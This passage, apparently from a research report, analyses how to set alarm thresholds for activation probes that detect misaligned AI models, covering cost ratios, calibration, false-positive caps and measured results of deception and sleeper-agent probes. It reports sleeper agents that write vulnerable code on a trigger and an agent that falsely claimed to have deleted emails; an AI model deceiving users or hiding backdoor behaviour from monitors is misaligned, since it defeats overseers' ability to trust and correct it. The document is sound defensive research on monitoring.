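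A developer that followed this rule and checked five models a year would see a trigger about once every two years and a correct one about once every 27 years, so staff could easily conclude that the detector is useless long before it catches anything. The formula treats C_F as fixed, but K, the credibility part of C_F, may grow with each false trigger. If it does, the best threshold is higher than the one the formula gives.

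### A weak detector and an expensive response

If a missed detection costs 1,000 times as much as a false trigger, the posterior cutoff falls to about 0.1%. The threshold drops to −0.16, below the average score of a harmless model, and 56% of harmless models trigger the detector. Only about 1.7% of triggers are correct.

Raising the cost ratio from 50 to 1,000 changes what the developer uses the detector for. With a ratio of 50, the 1% prior was below the cutoff, so the developer would respond to a model only if the detector gave it a reason to. With a ratio of 1,000, the prior is ten times the cutoff, so the developer would respond to every model without a detector and uses the detector to find models that don't need a response. But a detector this weak can clear only 44% of harmless models, so it reduces the expected cost from 0.99 to just 0.71.

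If the response is a pause that costs $1 billion for a harmless model, false triggers would cost an average of about $560 million per model checked. A developer that refuses to pay this may not believe that a missed detection costs 1,000 times as much as a false trigger. If it does believe this and still won't pay, it is unlikely to keep its commitment after a few triggers. A ratio of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with a large credibility cost, which limited the ratio to 200 in the earlier example.

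A more accurate detector would help far more than a different threshold. If the two groups' average scores were 4 apart instead of 2, with the same prior and a cost ratio of 1,000, a detector set to the best threshold would trigger on about 8% of harmless models instead of 56% and miss 0.5% of misaligned ones instead of 1.6%. The expected cost would fall to 0.13. Reducing the cost of a false trigger, for example by making the first response an investigation, would also make a low threshold easier to accept.

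### Turning probe scores into probabilities

The rule compares a probability with a cutoff, but a raw probe score is not a calibrated probability. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained a probe to detect deception and averaged its raw logits over all the tokens in a response. A logit is the logarithm of the odds and can be any positive or negative number, so comparing it with a probability cutoff of 1.96% makes no sense.

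A score between 0 and 1 can be just as misleading, because it reflects the mix of examples in the training data. Suppose the detector in the running example reports correct probabilities for a population in which half the models are misaligned. If the developer compared those probabilities directly with the 1.96% cutoff, the detector would trigger on 83% of harmless models, and the expected cost would be 0.82 instead of 0.22.

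Elkan's paper includes a correction for this. The developer multiplies the reported odds by the real prior odds and divides by the prior odds in the training data. For example, a score of 0.9 from a detector trained on half-and-half data means odds of 9 to 1. With a real prior of 1%, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. By the same calculation, a threshold of 1.96% on the corrected probability is equivalent to a threshold of 66% on the uncorrected score. The correction assumes that only the proportions of misaligned and aligned models differ between training and deployment. If researchers trained the detector on models deliberately made misaligned, and naturally misaligned models have different internals, the correction will give the wrong answer.

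A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 20% of the cases it rates at 20% are positive. Researchers usually fix poor calibration by fitting a correction on labelled examples that they did not use for training. In Platt scaling, which *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies to language models' answers, the correction is

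calibrated probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where p is the original score, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the labels. If the scores are already calibrated, a is 1 and b is 0. If they are too extreme, a is below 1 and pulls them towards the middle. Changing the prior from 50% to 1% simply subtracts ln(99), or about 4.6, from b.

Isotonic regression replaces this curve with steps that never go down as the score rises. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) shows that isotonic regression produces calibrated forecasts, and says that no amount of data can guarantee a low calibration error for Platt scaling. But isotonic regression, the more flexible method, can do worse when labelled cases are scarce, and a developer will probably have few models it knows are misaligned.

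*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on probes that judge whether medical answers are correct. The raw scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 100 calibration examples, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. Even after Platt scaling, only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style met the usual standard of 0.05.

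The same experiments show how a threshold can fail while the ranking remains fairly good. When the researchers rewrote textbook questions in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual speech, the AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average. But for one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A threshold set on one style could have triggered on nearly everything or almost nothing in another. The probes were built to detect factual errors in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to misalignment probes in much larger models. However, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration often gets worse when the data change.

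Calibration matters most near the cutoff, and a high cost ratio puts the cutoff where calibration is hardest to check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studied models that choose among options and report a probability for each. A common fix, scaling all the log-odds by a single factor, failed in the tail where an extreme cost ratio placed the threshold. The difficulty would be worse for misalignment, because to check a stated probability of 0.1%, a developer would need thousands of models with that score and would have to know which were misaligned.

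A small error in a predicted probability near the cutoff can remove the benefit of setting the cutoff by costs. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the cutoff is one third. One group of patients has a 40% chance of disease and should count as positive. Using a cutoff of one third instead of 50% reduces the average cost by 17%. But an overconfident model rates the same group at 23%, so both cutoffs classify it as negative and the whole reduction is lost.

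A developer doesn't need calibrated probabilities if it chooses the score threshold directly. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries each possible threshold on a validation set and keeps the one with the lowest cost. For misalignment, the developer would estimate the FPR and TPR at each threshold from labelled models, then calculate E from those rates and its own prior and costs. This works with badly calibrated scores as long as they rank models well. The developer still needs enough labelled models to estimate both rates, and those models must resemble the ones it will judge.

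### Costs in training or at the threshold

A developer could also build the costs into the detector by penalising missed detections more heavily during training, for example by changing the mix of examples. By Elkan's formula, a developer with a cost ratio of 50 could keep a cutoff of 50% by reducing the number of harmless training examples to one fiftieth, or by giving each one a fiftieth of the weight. Elkan argued that changing the balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, and recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards.

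More recent experiments suggest that weighting errors by their cost during training can make a model perform worse. In *Misaligned by Design*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Autor, Caplin and colleagues trained neural networks to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. For one version, they counted pneumonia cases 99 times as much as others during training. They trained the other without this weighting and applied the factor of 99 to its predictions afterwards. They then scored both with the weighted penalty used to train the first. The second version had a lower average penalty over five runs, 0.749 against 0.805.

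The pattern held for three other chest conditions and two sets of everyday images. The penalty was 1% to 7% lower for the X-rays, and 15% and 27% lower for the two image sets. Decisions improved less, as expected, since a better probability changes a decision only if it moves a case across the cutoff. The improvement was about 6% for pneumonia and, on average, zero for two of the other chest conditions.

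Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a network learns from how it uses that knowledge. With a weight of 99, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. The network gains little by learning to tell these patients apart, so it learns less. If the weight is applied only after training, the network still has to learn to distinguish them.

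This is probably a good default for misalignment detectors, but the evidence is indirect. The networks in the experiments learned their own features from images, while a linear probe only learns weights on existing activations, so weighting the training loss may harm it less. The researchers also note that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so a developer with a cutoff near 0.1% should compare both methods on models it did not use for training.

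Whatever these experiments show, keeping costs out of training lets the developer change the threshold without retraining the detector. For example, the developer can lower it if a competitor pauses and the cost of a false trigger falls. A regulator can use the same scores to set a threshold based on society's costs. *Removable Defects* says that a system whose threshold "cannot be re-priced is mis-built". A public commitment to one fixed score has this fault unless it includes rules for when and how the developer may change the number.

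### When the prior or the costs are wrong

The threshold depends on the prior and the costs only through the ratio (1 − π)C_F/(πC_M), so overstating the prior odds tenfold lowers the threshold exactly as much as overstating C_M tenfold, by 1.15 in the running example. Two people who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on a threshold if their estimates of C_M/C_F differ by the same factor in the opposite direction.

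Small errors matter little. Suppose the true prior is 1% and the true cost ratio is 50, but the developer sets its threshold using a combined ratio that is wrong:

| Error in the combined ratio | Score threshold | FPR | TPR | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 0.19 | 42% | 96% | 0.44 |
| Half the true value | 0.99 | 16% | 84% | 0.24 |
| None | 1.34 | 9.0% | 74% | 0.22 |
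| Twice the true value | 1.69 | 4.6% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Ten times too high | 2.49 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.35 |

An error of a factor of two adds less than 10% to the cost, because near the best threshold the savings on false triggers almost cancel the losses on missed detections, or vice versa. An error of a factor of ten adds 60% to 100%, but the developer still does better than if it never responded.

The uncertainty about catastrophic harm is far larger than a factor of ten. In the earlier examples, C_M ranged from a negative value to 250,000 times C_F. The developer should never respond if C_M is negative, but if it is 250,000 times C_F, the best threshold would trigger on 99.8% of harmless models.

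Feng and colleagues say that these costs are unknown in most applications and that assigning them is sometimes difficult or immoral. Research on activation detectors has the same gap. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) gives a version of the cost rule for probes that monitor AI agents, with an extra term for the cost of running the monitor. But in the experiments, Gao doesn't measure what a false review or a blocked task costs, and instead limits the false alarm rate.

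## The threshold that caps the false-positive rate

The other standard way to set a threshold is to limit the false-positive rate, as Gao does. The developer fixes α, the highest false-positive rate it will accept, and looks for the rule that catches the most misaligned models without exceeding α. This requires neither a prior nor a cost for either error, which is an advantage when the costs are so uncertain.

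### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933) derived the best rule in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The developer should trigger whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant k, set so that the FPR equals α. No other rule with an FPR of α or less has a higher TPR, a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

To see why, suppose a different rule has an FPR no higher than the likelihood-ratio rule's. Triggering on a given score adds to both the FPR and the TPR, and the likelihood ratio is the number of points of TPR added per point of FPR. Compared with the likelihood-ratio rule, the other rule drops some scores and adds others. Every score it drops has a ratio above k, so dropping them lowers the TPR by more than k points for each point of FPR removed. Every score it adds has a ratio of k or less, so adding them raises the TPR by at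 most k points for each point of FPR added. The other rule can't add more FPR than it removes, so its TPR can't be higher.

In the running example, α = 1% gives a threshold of 2.33, where the likelihood ratio is 14.2 and the TPR is 37%. If the developer also triggered on unusually low scores, perhaps to be more cautious, keeping the FPR at 1% would require cutoffs at −2.58 and 2.58, and the TPR would fall to 28%. The detector would miss the 9% of misaligned models that score between 2.33 and 2.58, and would catch almost none with the low cutoff because misaligned models almost never score that low.

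The lemma assumes that harmless models' scores follow one known distribution and misaligned models' scores follow another. The second part of this assumption is doubtful because models can be misaligned in many ways. In the running example, this does not affect the choice of threshold, because 2.33 depends only on harmless models' scores and remains the best choice for any group of misaligned models whose scores have a higher mean and the same spread. However, the share of misaligned models that the detector catches does depend on their mean score. If that mean were 1 instead of 2, the TPR would be 9%, and the developer could not learn this by checking the FPR.

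### The cost ratio that a cap implies

With a prior of 1% and a missed detection that costs 50 times as much as a false trigger, the expected cost at α = 1% is

0.99 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.628 × 50 ≈ 0.32

The cost-minimising threshold of 1.34 had an expected cost of 0.22. Compared with that threshold, the cap cuts false triggers from 9% of harmless models to 1%, but raises missed detections from about 26% of misaligned models to 63%.

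A developer can choose α = 1% without ever mentioning costs, but the choice still implies something about them. At the cost-minimising threshold, the likelihood ratio equals (1 − π)C_F/(πC_M). Setting this equal to 14.2, with π at 1%, gives

C_M / C_F = 99 / 14.2 ≈ 7

In this example, a 1% cap on the false-positive rate is the best choice only if a missed detection costs about seven times as much as a false trigger. Feng and colleagues relate the cap to the cost-based rule through the posterior probability of misalignment. Both rules trigger when that probability passes a cutoff, but finding the cutoff under a cap requires knowing the score distributions. The 1% cap puts the cutoff at 12.5%, compared with 1.96% for a cost ratio of 50.

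The implied ratio also depends on the prior, even though the developer didn't need a prior to apply the cap:

| α | Score threshold | TPR | Implied C_M ÷ C_F if π = 0.1% | If π = 1% | If π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 570 | 56 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 275 | 27 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 70 | 7.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 15 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

Someone who assigns misalignment a 10% prior and still caps the false-positive rate at α = 1% is acting as if missing a misaligned model were less bad than flagging a harmless one. Few people who hold that prior would accept this if they saw it written down.

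A better detector also changes the implied cost ratio. If the two groups' means were 4 apart rather than 2, a 1% cap would be optimal for a ratio of 27 instead of 7, even though the actual costs were the same. The loss from choosing the wrong α would also be much smaller, because the detector would catch 95% of misaligned models at the 1% cap.

The Neyman-Pearson rule sets the FPR at α, even when a lower FPR would reduce the expected cost. In the running example, if both errors cost the same, the best FPR is 0.05%. A developer that set the FPR at 1% would have an expected cost of 0.016 per model, compared with 0.01 if it never responded. A developer that means α only as a ceiling should calculate both the Neyman-Pearson threshold and the threshold that minimizes expected cost, then use the higher one.

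### Where α could come from

Neyman and Pearson (1928) wrote that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "can very rarely be expressed in numerical terms". They thought of a test as a tool for someone who would weigh its result against less precise impressions and then decide. With an automatic commitment, nobody weighs the result before acting, so it matters more to get α right beforehand.

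The simplest way to choose α, the cap on the false-positive rate, is to set a budget for false triggers. A developer that checks five models a year, nearly all of them harmless, will see a false trigger about once in 20 years at α = 1% and once in two years at α = 10%. If each false trigger costs $1 billion, they cost an average of $50 million or $500 million a year, respectively. A finance department can understand these figures, and they don't require an estimate of catastrophic harm, but they leave out missed detections.

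A developer could also start from the TPR it wants and choose α to reach it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) presents a version of the ROC curve for this purpose. For each limit that the true FPR is unlikely to exceed, the curve shows the range in which the TPR probably lies. In one simulation with 1,000 cases and group means 1 apart, keeping misses at or below 50% required an FPR limit of more than 20%. A limit of 16% would have been enough if the distributions had been known exactly instead of learned from a limited sample. The drawback of choosing α this way is that a worse detector gets a looser cap, whatever a false trigger costs.

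Feng and colleagues mention that unknown costs can be handled by setting the cost ratio to the inverse of the ratio between the class sizes. With a 1% prior, a miss would then count 99 times as much as a false trigger, the threshold would be 1 and the FPR would be 16%. The prior cancels out, so the threshold is the same however rare misalignment is. But this assumes that a miss should count for more as misalignment gets rarer, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

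### Deriving α from costs in drug trials

Drug trials in the United States conventionally set α, the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, at 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the α that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would use if it minimised the expected harm to patients.

An earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. In their model, one group of patients in a trial receives the new drug, and another group of the same size receives a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug if the standardised difference between the groups exceeds a threshold. Approving an ineffective drug exposes future patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting an effective one leaves them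 with the disease.

To compare these harms, Montazerhodjat and Lo gave each disease a severity between 0 and 1, using American health data from 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with disability weight each year by how disabling the condition is. They applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment and used the result, 0.07, as the cost per patient of approving any ineffective drug. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting an effective drug for it costs about ten times as much as approving an ineffective one.

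The trial itself has costs as well. A larger trial gives an ineffective drug to more people, and it delays an effective one for everybody. The model therefore chooses the trial's size and its threshold together, after giving the drug a 50% prior chance of working. It produced these results, among others:

| Disease | Severity | Optimal α | Patients per group | Chance of approving an effective drug |
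|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 98.7% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 | 98.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 98.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard 2.5% threshold is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

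By Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula, a conventional trial with an α of 2.5% and an 85% chance of approving an effective drug is optimal only if rejecting an effective drug does a quarter as much harm as approving an ineffective one. They concluded that this standard suits only mild diseases. They point out that the conventional error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

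The optimal α is sensitive to the prior. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works rises from 50% to 60%, the optimal α rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Most of that increase occurs because the best trial is now smaller, so it is worse at distinguishing drugs that work from drugs that don't. If the trial stayed at its original size, α would rise only to about 33% by the paper's formulas. The optimal α also depends on the single figure for side effects. If that figure were twice as high and the trial stayed the same size, the optimal α for pancreatic cancer would be about 20%.

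The best FPR in the running example varies at least as widely, from 0.05% at a cost ratio of 1 to 26% at a ratio of 200. But the calculation is easier for drugs, for two reasons. First, public health agencies have counted deaths and disability for each disease, whereas nobody has comparable data on the harm from misaligned models. Second, a regulator can ask for more patients. With 1,027 patients in each group, the average results for effective and ineffective drugs are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so even a demanding threshold rejects few effective drugs. A developer can average a detector's score over more transcripts, but this removes only the noise within each model, not the differences between harmless models.

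Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, companies and policymakers, could estimate the costs of the two errors in drug approval, while the FDA kept the final decision. A similar board for AI could estimate costs that include harm to people other than the developer, which the developer has reason to undercount.

Regulators have been slow to let α vary. The FDA has issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, to judge whether a drug is safe and effective. But the first approach it proposes for designing a Bayesian trial is to calibrate it to the conventional false-positive rate, as the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment.

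### Which error to cap

Researchers who apply the Neyman-Pearson approach to classification usually cap the rate of the more serious error. For cancer, Tong and colleagues consider that error to be failing to diagnose a patient who has the disease. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) likewise limits the false-negative rate and accepts whatever false-positive rate results. By this reasoning, a developer that thinks misses are 50 times as bad as false triggers should cap the miss rate.

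In the running example, a developer that allowed at most 5% of misaligned models to escape would set the threshold at 0.36 and trigger on 36% of harmless models. This is optimal if a miss is about 360 times as bad as a false trigger. Allowing at most 1% to escape would mean triggering on 63% of harmless models, which is optimal if a miss is about 1,400 times as bad. Both ratios exceed the ceiling of 200 from the earlier example of lost credibility.

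The bigger obstacle is data, because to cap an error rate, a developer needs a representative sample of the cases in which that error can occur. Sometimes such a sample exists even for rare disasters. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 historical records from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, and 60 of the records preceded a state-led mass killing. They capped the chance of missing such a killing, and their results suggested a limit of about 20%, with 90% confidence, for users willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of cases where no killing followed.

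Those 60 mass killings were real events, but developers have no comparable collection of naturally misaligned models and would have to use models that researchers made misaligned on purpose. Suppose the deliberately misaligned models have a mean score of 2, but naturally misaligned ones have a mean of 1. A threshold of 0.36, chosen to miss 5% of the first group, would then miss 26% of the second. A cap on false triggers would still hold because it doesn't depend on misaligned models, but the detector would catch far fewer of them than its developer expected.

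Harmless models are easier to find, but a developer can't be sure that every model in the harmless group is harmless. Yao and colleagues studied this kind of contamination using the same two score distributions as the running example. In their calibration group, 15% of the cases belonged to the other class, and the threshold that 5% of the group exceeded was 2.52 instead of 1.64. If the group is meant to contain only harmless models, the true FPR at that threshold is 0.6%, well within the cap, but the TPR falls from 64% to 30%.

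Contamination therefore makes the detector trigger too rarely, though the effect is modest at lower levels. If 1% of the supposedly harmless models were misaligned and α were 1%, the threshold would rise from 2.33 to about 2.47 and the TPR would fall from 37% to 32%. Yao and colleagues devised a correction, but it keeps the cap reliable only if the user does not overestimate the contamination. A developer would have to set a lower bound on the share of its supposedly harmless models that are misaligned, which is close to the prior that the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

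### Certifying a cap from a finite sample

So far the developer has known the exact distribution of harmless scores. In practice it has only a sample, and the obvious method is to choose the threshold that a share α of the sample exceeds. The true FPR then exceeds α about half the time, because the sample's cutoff is an estimate of the true one and is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong and colleagues showed this by generating 1,000 datasets from the running example's two distributions, each with 1,000 cases, half of them harmless on average. They set each threshold so that the FPR in the sample was at most 5%, but only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

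No method can guarantee the cap, because any sample might be unrepresentative by chance. The developer also chooses δ, the accepted chance that the true FPR exceeds α as a result. If δ is 5%, about one calibration in 20 may produce a threshold that breaks the cap.

Tong and colleagues call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any detector that produces a score. The developer randomly splits its harmless cases in half and trains the detector on one half, along with the misaligned cases. It then scores the n cases in the other half and sorts those scores from lowest to highest. The algorithm uses the k-th score in this list, called the k-th order statistic, as the threshold, so it only has to choose k.

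Consider the level that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold lies below that level. For the k-th lowest score to lie below it, at least k of the n scores must do so, and each one does with probability 1 − α. The chance of breaking the cap is therefore at most

v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The algorithm takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ. With 100 harmless cases and both α and δ at 5%, k is 99, so only one case in the sample may score above the threshold. The obvious method would have allowed five.

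The strictest possible choice is the highest score in the sample, k = n. If even that fails, this method can't certify any finite threshold. All n scores lie below the critical level with probability (1 − α)^n, so the developer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this comes to 59 harmless cases for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%, or roughly three divided by α. Accepting more risk of an unrepresentative sample reduces these numbers surprisingly little. With δ = 10%, α = 5% still requires 45 cases.

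Meeting the minimum only makes a certificate possible, and the resulting threshold may be much stricter than α requires. For the running example with α and δ at 5%, the typical results, meaning the medians over many possible samples, are:

| Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Cases allowed above it | Typical true FPR | Typical TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 45% |
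| 500 | 16 | 3.3% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 5% | 64% |

A developer with only 59 cases would miss about 61% of misaligned models, compared with 36% if it knew the harmless distribution exactly. More data from harmless models therefore helps the developer catch misaligned ones, even though the developer learns nothing new about misalignment from it.

The certificate holds only if the cases are independent of one another and the cases that the developer later judges come from the same distribution. Tong and colleagues name the requirement for independent, identically distributed data as a limitation of their algorithm. A developer that recalibrates for each new generation of models takes the risk δ each time. Over ten generations with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one threshold breaks the cap could be as high as 40%.

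### When the alarm unit is a whole model

If a commitment applies to whole models, each case in these calculations is a whole model. A developer that adds five harmless models a year to its calibration set would need about 12 years to certify an FPR of 5%, 60 years for 1% and 600 years for 0.1%. By then, results from its early models would be weak evidence about its current ones.

With fewer models, the developer can certify only a looser cap. The tightest cap available with n harmless models is 1 − δ^(1/n), which for δ = 5% gives:

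| Harmless models | Tightest FPR cap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A developer might run its detector on five harmless models, see no triggers and report a false-positive rate of zero. But if the true rate were 40%, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing no triggers.

Thousands of transcripts from one model can't replace a sample of many models, because they show only how that one model scores. Suppose harmless models' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example, and transcripts from any one model vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer calibrates on thousands of transcripts from a model whose average is 0, it will set the threshold for a 0.1% FPR at about 0.31. But about 38% of harmless models have an average above 0.31, so the true FPR for whole models is nearly 400 times the 0.1% the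 developer thinks it has certified.

Gao makes the same point about AI agents, arguing that multiple scores from one task do not count as independent calibration cases. One experiment monitored an agent that used a web browser. Its test data contained 2,237 scores, each taken just before the agent acted, but its calibration data included only 23 independent task templates with safe outcomes. These were too few to support a cap of 5% or even 10%, so no finite threshold qualified and the monitor never triggered. Gao reported this as an abstention, not as an FPR of zero. Similarly, a developer that promised to cap false triggers on whole models at 1% but had only 20 harmless models could certify only a threshold that no model could exceed.

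The requirement is stricter if the developer derives a model's FPR from the FPR for single transcripts. The earlier commitment triggers if any of 100 transcripts crosses the threshold. By a bound that Gao gives, the model's FPR could be anywhere from the single-transcript rate to 100 times that rate, unless the transcripts are independent. To guarantee a 1% FPR for the model, the developer would have to cap the transcript rate at 0.01%, which takes 29,956 independent transcripts, each from a different model.

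Calibrating on transcripts from the model being judged limits how often the detector triggers on that model, whether or not the model is harmless. With 2,995 independent transcripts, a developer could certify that no more than 0.1% of the model's transcripts would cross the threshold. Those triggers would be false only if the model is harmless, which the detector was supposed to help decide. If the model is misaligned throughout, this method would set the threshold so high that the detector would almost never trigger on it.

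Training many models specifically for calibration is better but expensive. Small models are cheap enough to train by the hundred, but their scores may not resemble those of a frontier model. Fine-tuned versions of one large model are more like a frontier model, but they share nearly all their training, so 59 of them count as far fewer than 59 independent cases.

The remaining option is to assume a shape for the distribution of harmless models' scores. If the distribution is normal, the developer can estimate its mean and standard deviation from 20 models and extrapolate into the tail. According to standard tables for this problem, the developer can be 95% confident of an FPR of at most 1% by setting the threshold 3.3 standard deviations above the sample mean. In the running example, this threshold would typically catch about 10% of misaligned models, compared with 37% if the developer knew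 the distribution exactly. Gao has good reason to refuse to extrapolate this way, because the calculation depends on the shape of the distribution in a region where the developer has probably never seen a harmless model.

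## What activation detectors achieve at low false-positive rates

The score distributions in the running example are known exactly, but for a real detector, researchers have to measure the TPR and FPR on labelled cases. Many report only the AUROC. A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still catch very little once its threshold is strict enough to make false triggers rare, and a threshold that suits one set of cases can fail on another. Most of the detectors that researchers have tested this way detect something other than misalignment, such as harmful prompts or misleading reports, and they score prompts or tasks, not whole models.

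### How a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate

In 2024 Anthropic built probes to catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. These models then wrote vulnerable code or insulted the user. Anthropic needed almost no data to build the probes. It took pairs of short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as the probe's direction. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes' AUROC was above 99%.

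The table shows the headline probe's results at three thresholds. For comparison, the last column gives the TPR that the running example's normal distributions would produce if their means were far enough apart for an AUROC of 99%.

| FPR | Measured TPR | TPR with normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 58% |
| 1% | 89% | 83% |
| 5% | 97% | 95% |

At FPRs of 1% and 5%, the probe caught slightly more cases than the normal distributions would give, but at 0.1% it caught fewer than half as many. The AUROC does not show these differences because it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a detector that caught no cases there and every case at higher FPRs would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

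Suppose the same rates held for whole models, with a prior of 1% and a missed detection that costs 50 times as much as a false trigger. The expected cost would be about 0.06 at an FPR of 1% and 0.37 at 0.1%, compared with 0.50 for never responding. A developer that tightened its cap from 1% to 0.1% as a precaution would lose most of the detector's benefit. The real rates for whole models are unknown, because each test case was a prompt given to a model already known to be a sleeper agent. The measured rates show how well the probe picked out the prompts that set off bad behaviour, not how well it could tell a sleeper agent from an ordinary model.

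In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper drop between false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added pressure that made an honest report awkward, such as an order from a superior or a corrupted file. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. One agent used up its quota of queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones it was supposed to.

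A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on these runs. It caught all 37 runs with false claims at an FPR of 5%, but 21 (57%) at 2% and only 7 (19%) at 1%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 74%, 36% and 18% of 39 runs at the same three FPRs.

These figures are less favourable than they look, because the FPR is measured per turn and the TPR per run. The FPR is the share of harmless turns (single steps of the agent's work) that trigger the probe. The TPR is the share of deceptive runs in which at least one point scores above the threshold. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, an FPR of 2% per turn would mean that about 28% of harmless 16-turn runs triggered the probe at least once. The threshold that caught every run with a false claim had an FPR of 5% per turn, which would raise that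 share to 56%.

The target was any misleading report, whatever the reason for it, so an agent that was merely careless could count as deceptive. The runs came from Google's Gemini models, but to get activations they could read, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model. A probe used this way can respond only to what is visible in the transcript, so it can't test whether an agent's own activations show deception that is hidden from its text.

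### Thresholds fixed before the test

A commitment has to name its threshold before anyone knows how the next models will score. Gao tested monitors under this condition in four settings, using the order-statistic method to choose thresholds for FPR caps of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. Gao then locked the thresholds and applied them to new cases. None of the four targets was misalignment. The results for monitors that used only activations were:

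| What the monitor had to predict | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and TPR at the 5% cap | FPR and TPR at the 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Whether a small Llama model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in data it reads | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
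| Whether an agent's task in a web browser will fail | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of cases, and none of these monitors did at either cap. The monitor for high-stakes requests had the highest AUROC, but at the 5% cap it caught only half of those requests, while the refusal monitor caught 72% of refusals. This is partly because the calibration sample was small. With 69 harmless cases, the method could certify only the highest score in the sample as the 5% threshold, and the actual FPR was 1%. The browser monitor also had a respectable AUROC, but its 23 calibration cases were too few to certify either cap.

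More calibration data would not have fixed the refusal monitor's missed detections. Even if Gao had skipped the safety margin and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the calibration cases exceeded, the monitor would have caught only 75% of refusals, because the rest had scores too similar to those of ordinary requests. At the 10% cap, skipping the margin would have raised the TPR from 78% to 81%, but the FPR would have been 11.4%, above the cap.

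Gao compared monitors that used activations with monitors that used only visible information, such as the text of the request. For high-stakes requests at the 5% cap, adding activations to the text monitor raised the TPR from 38% to 64%, and for refusals from 61% to 72%. Activations did not help detect agents that followed planted instructions. For these agents, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught exactly the same cases at the 10% cap.

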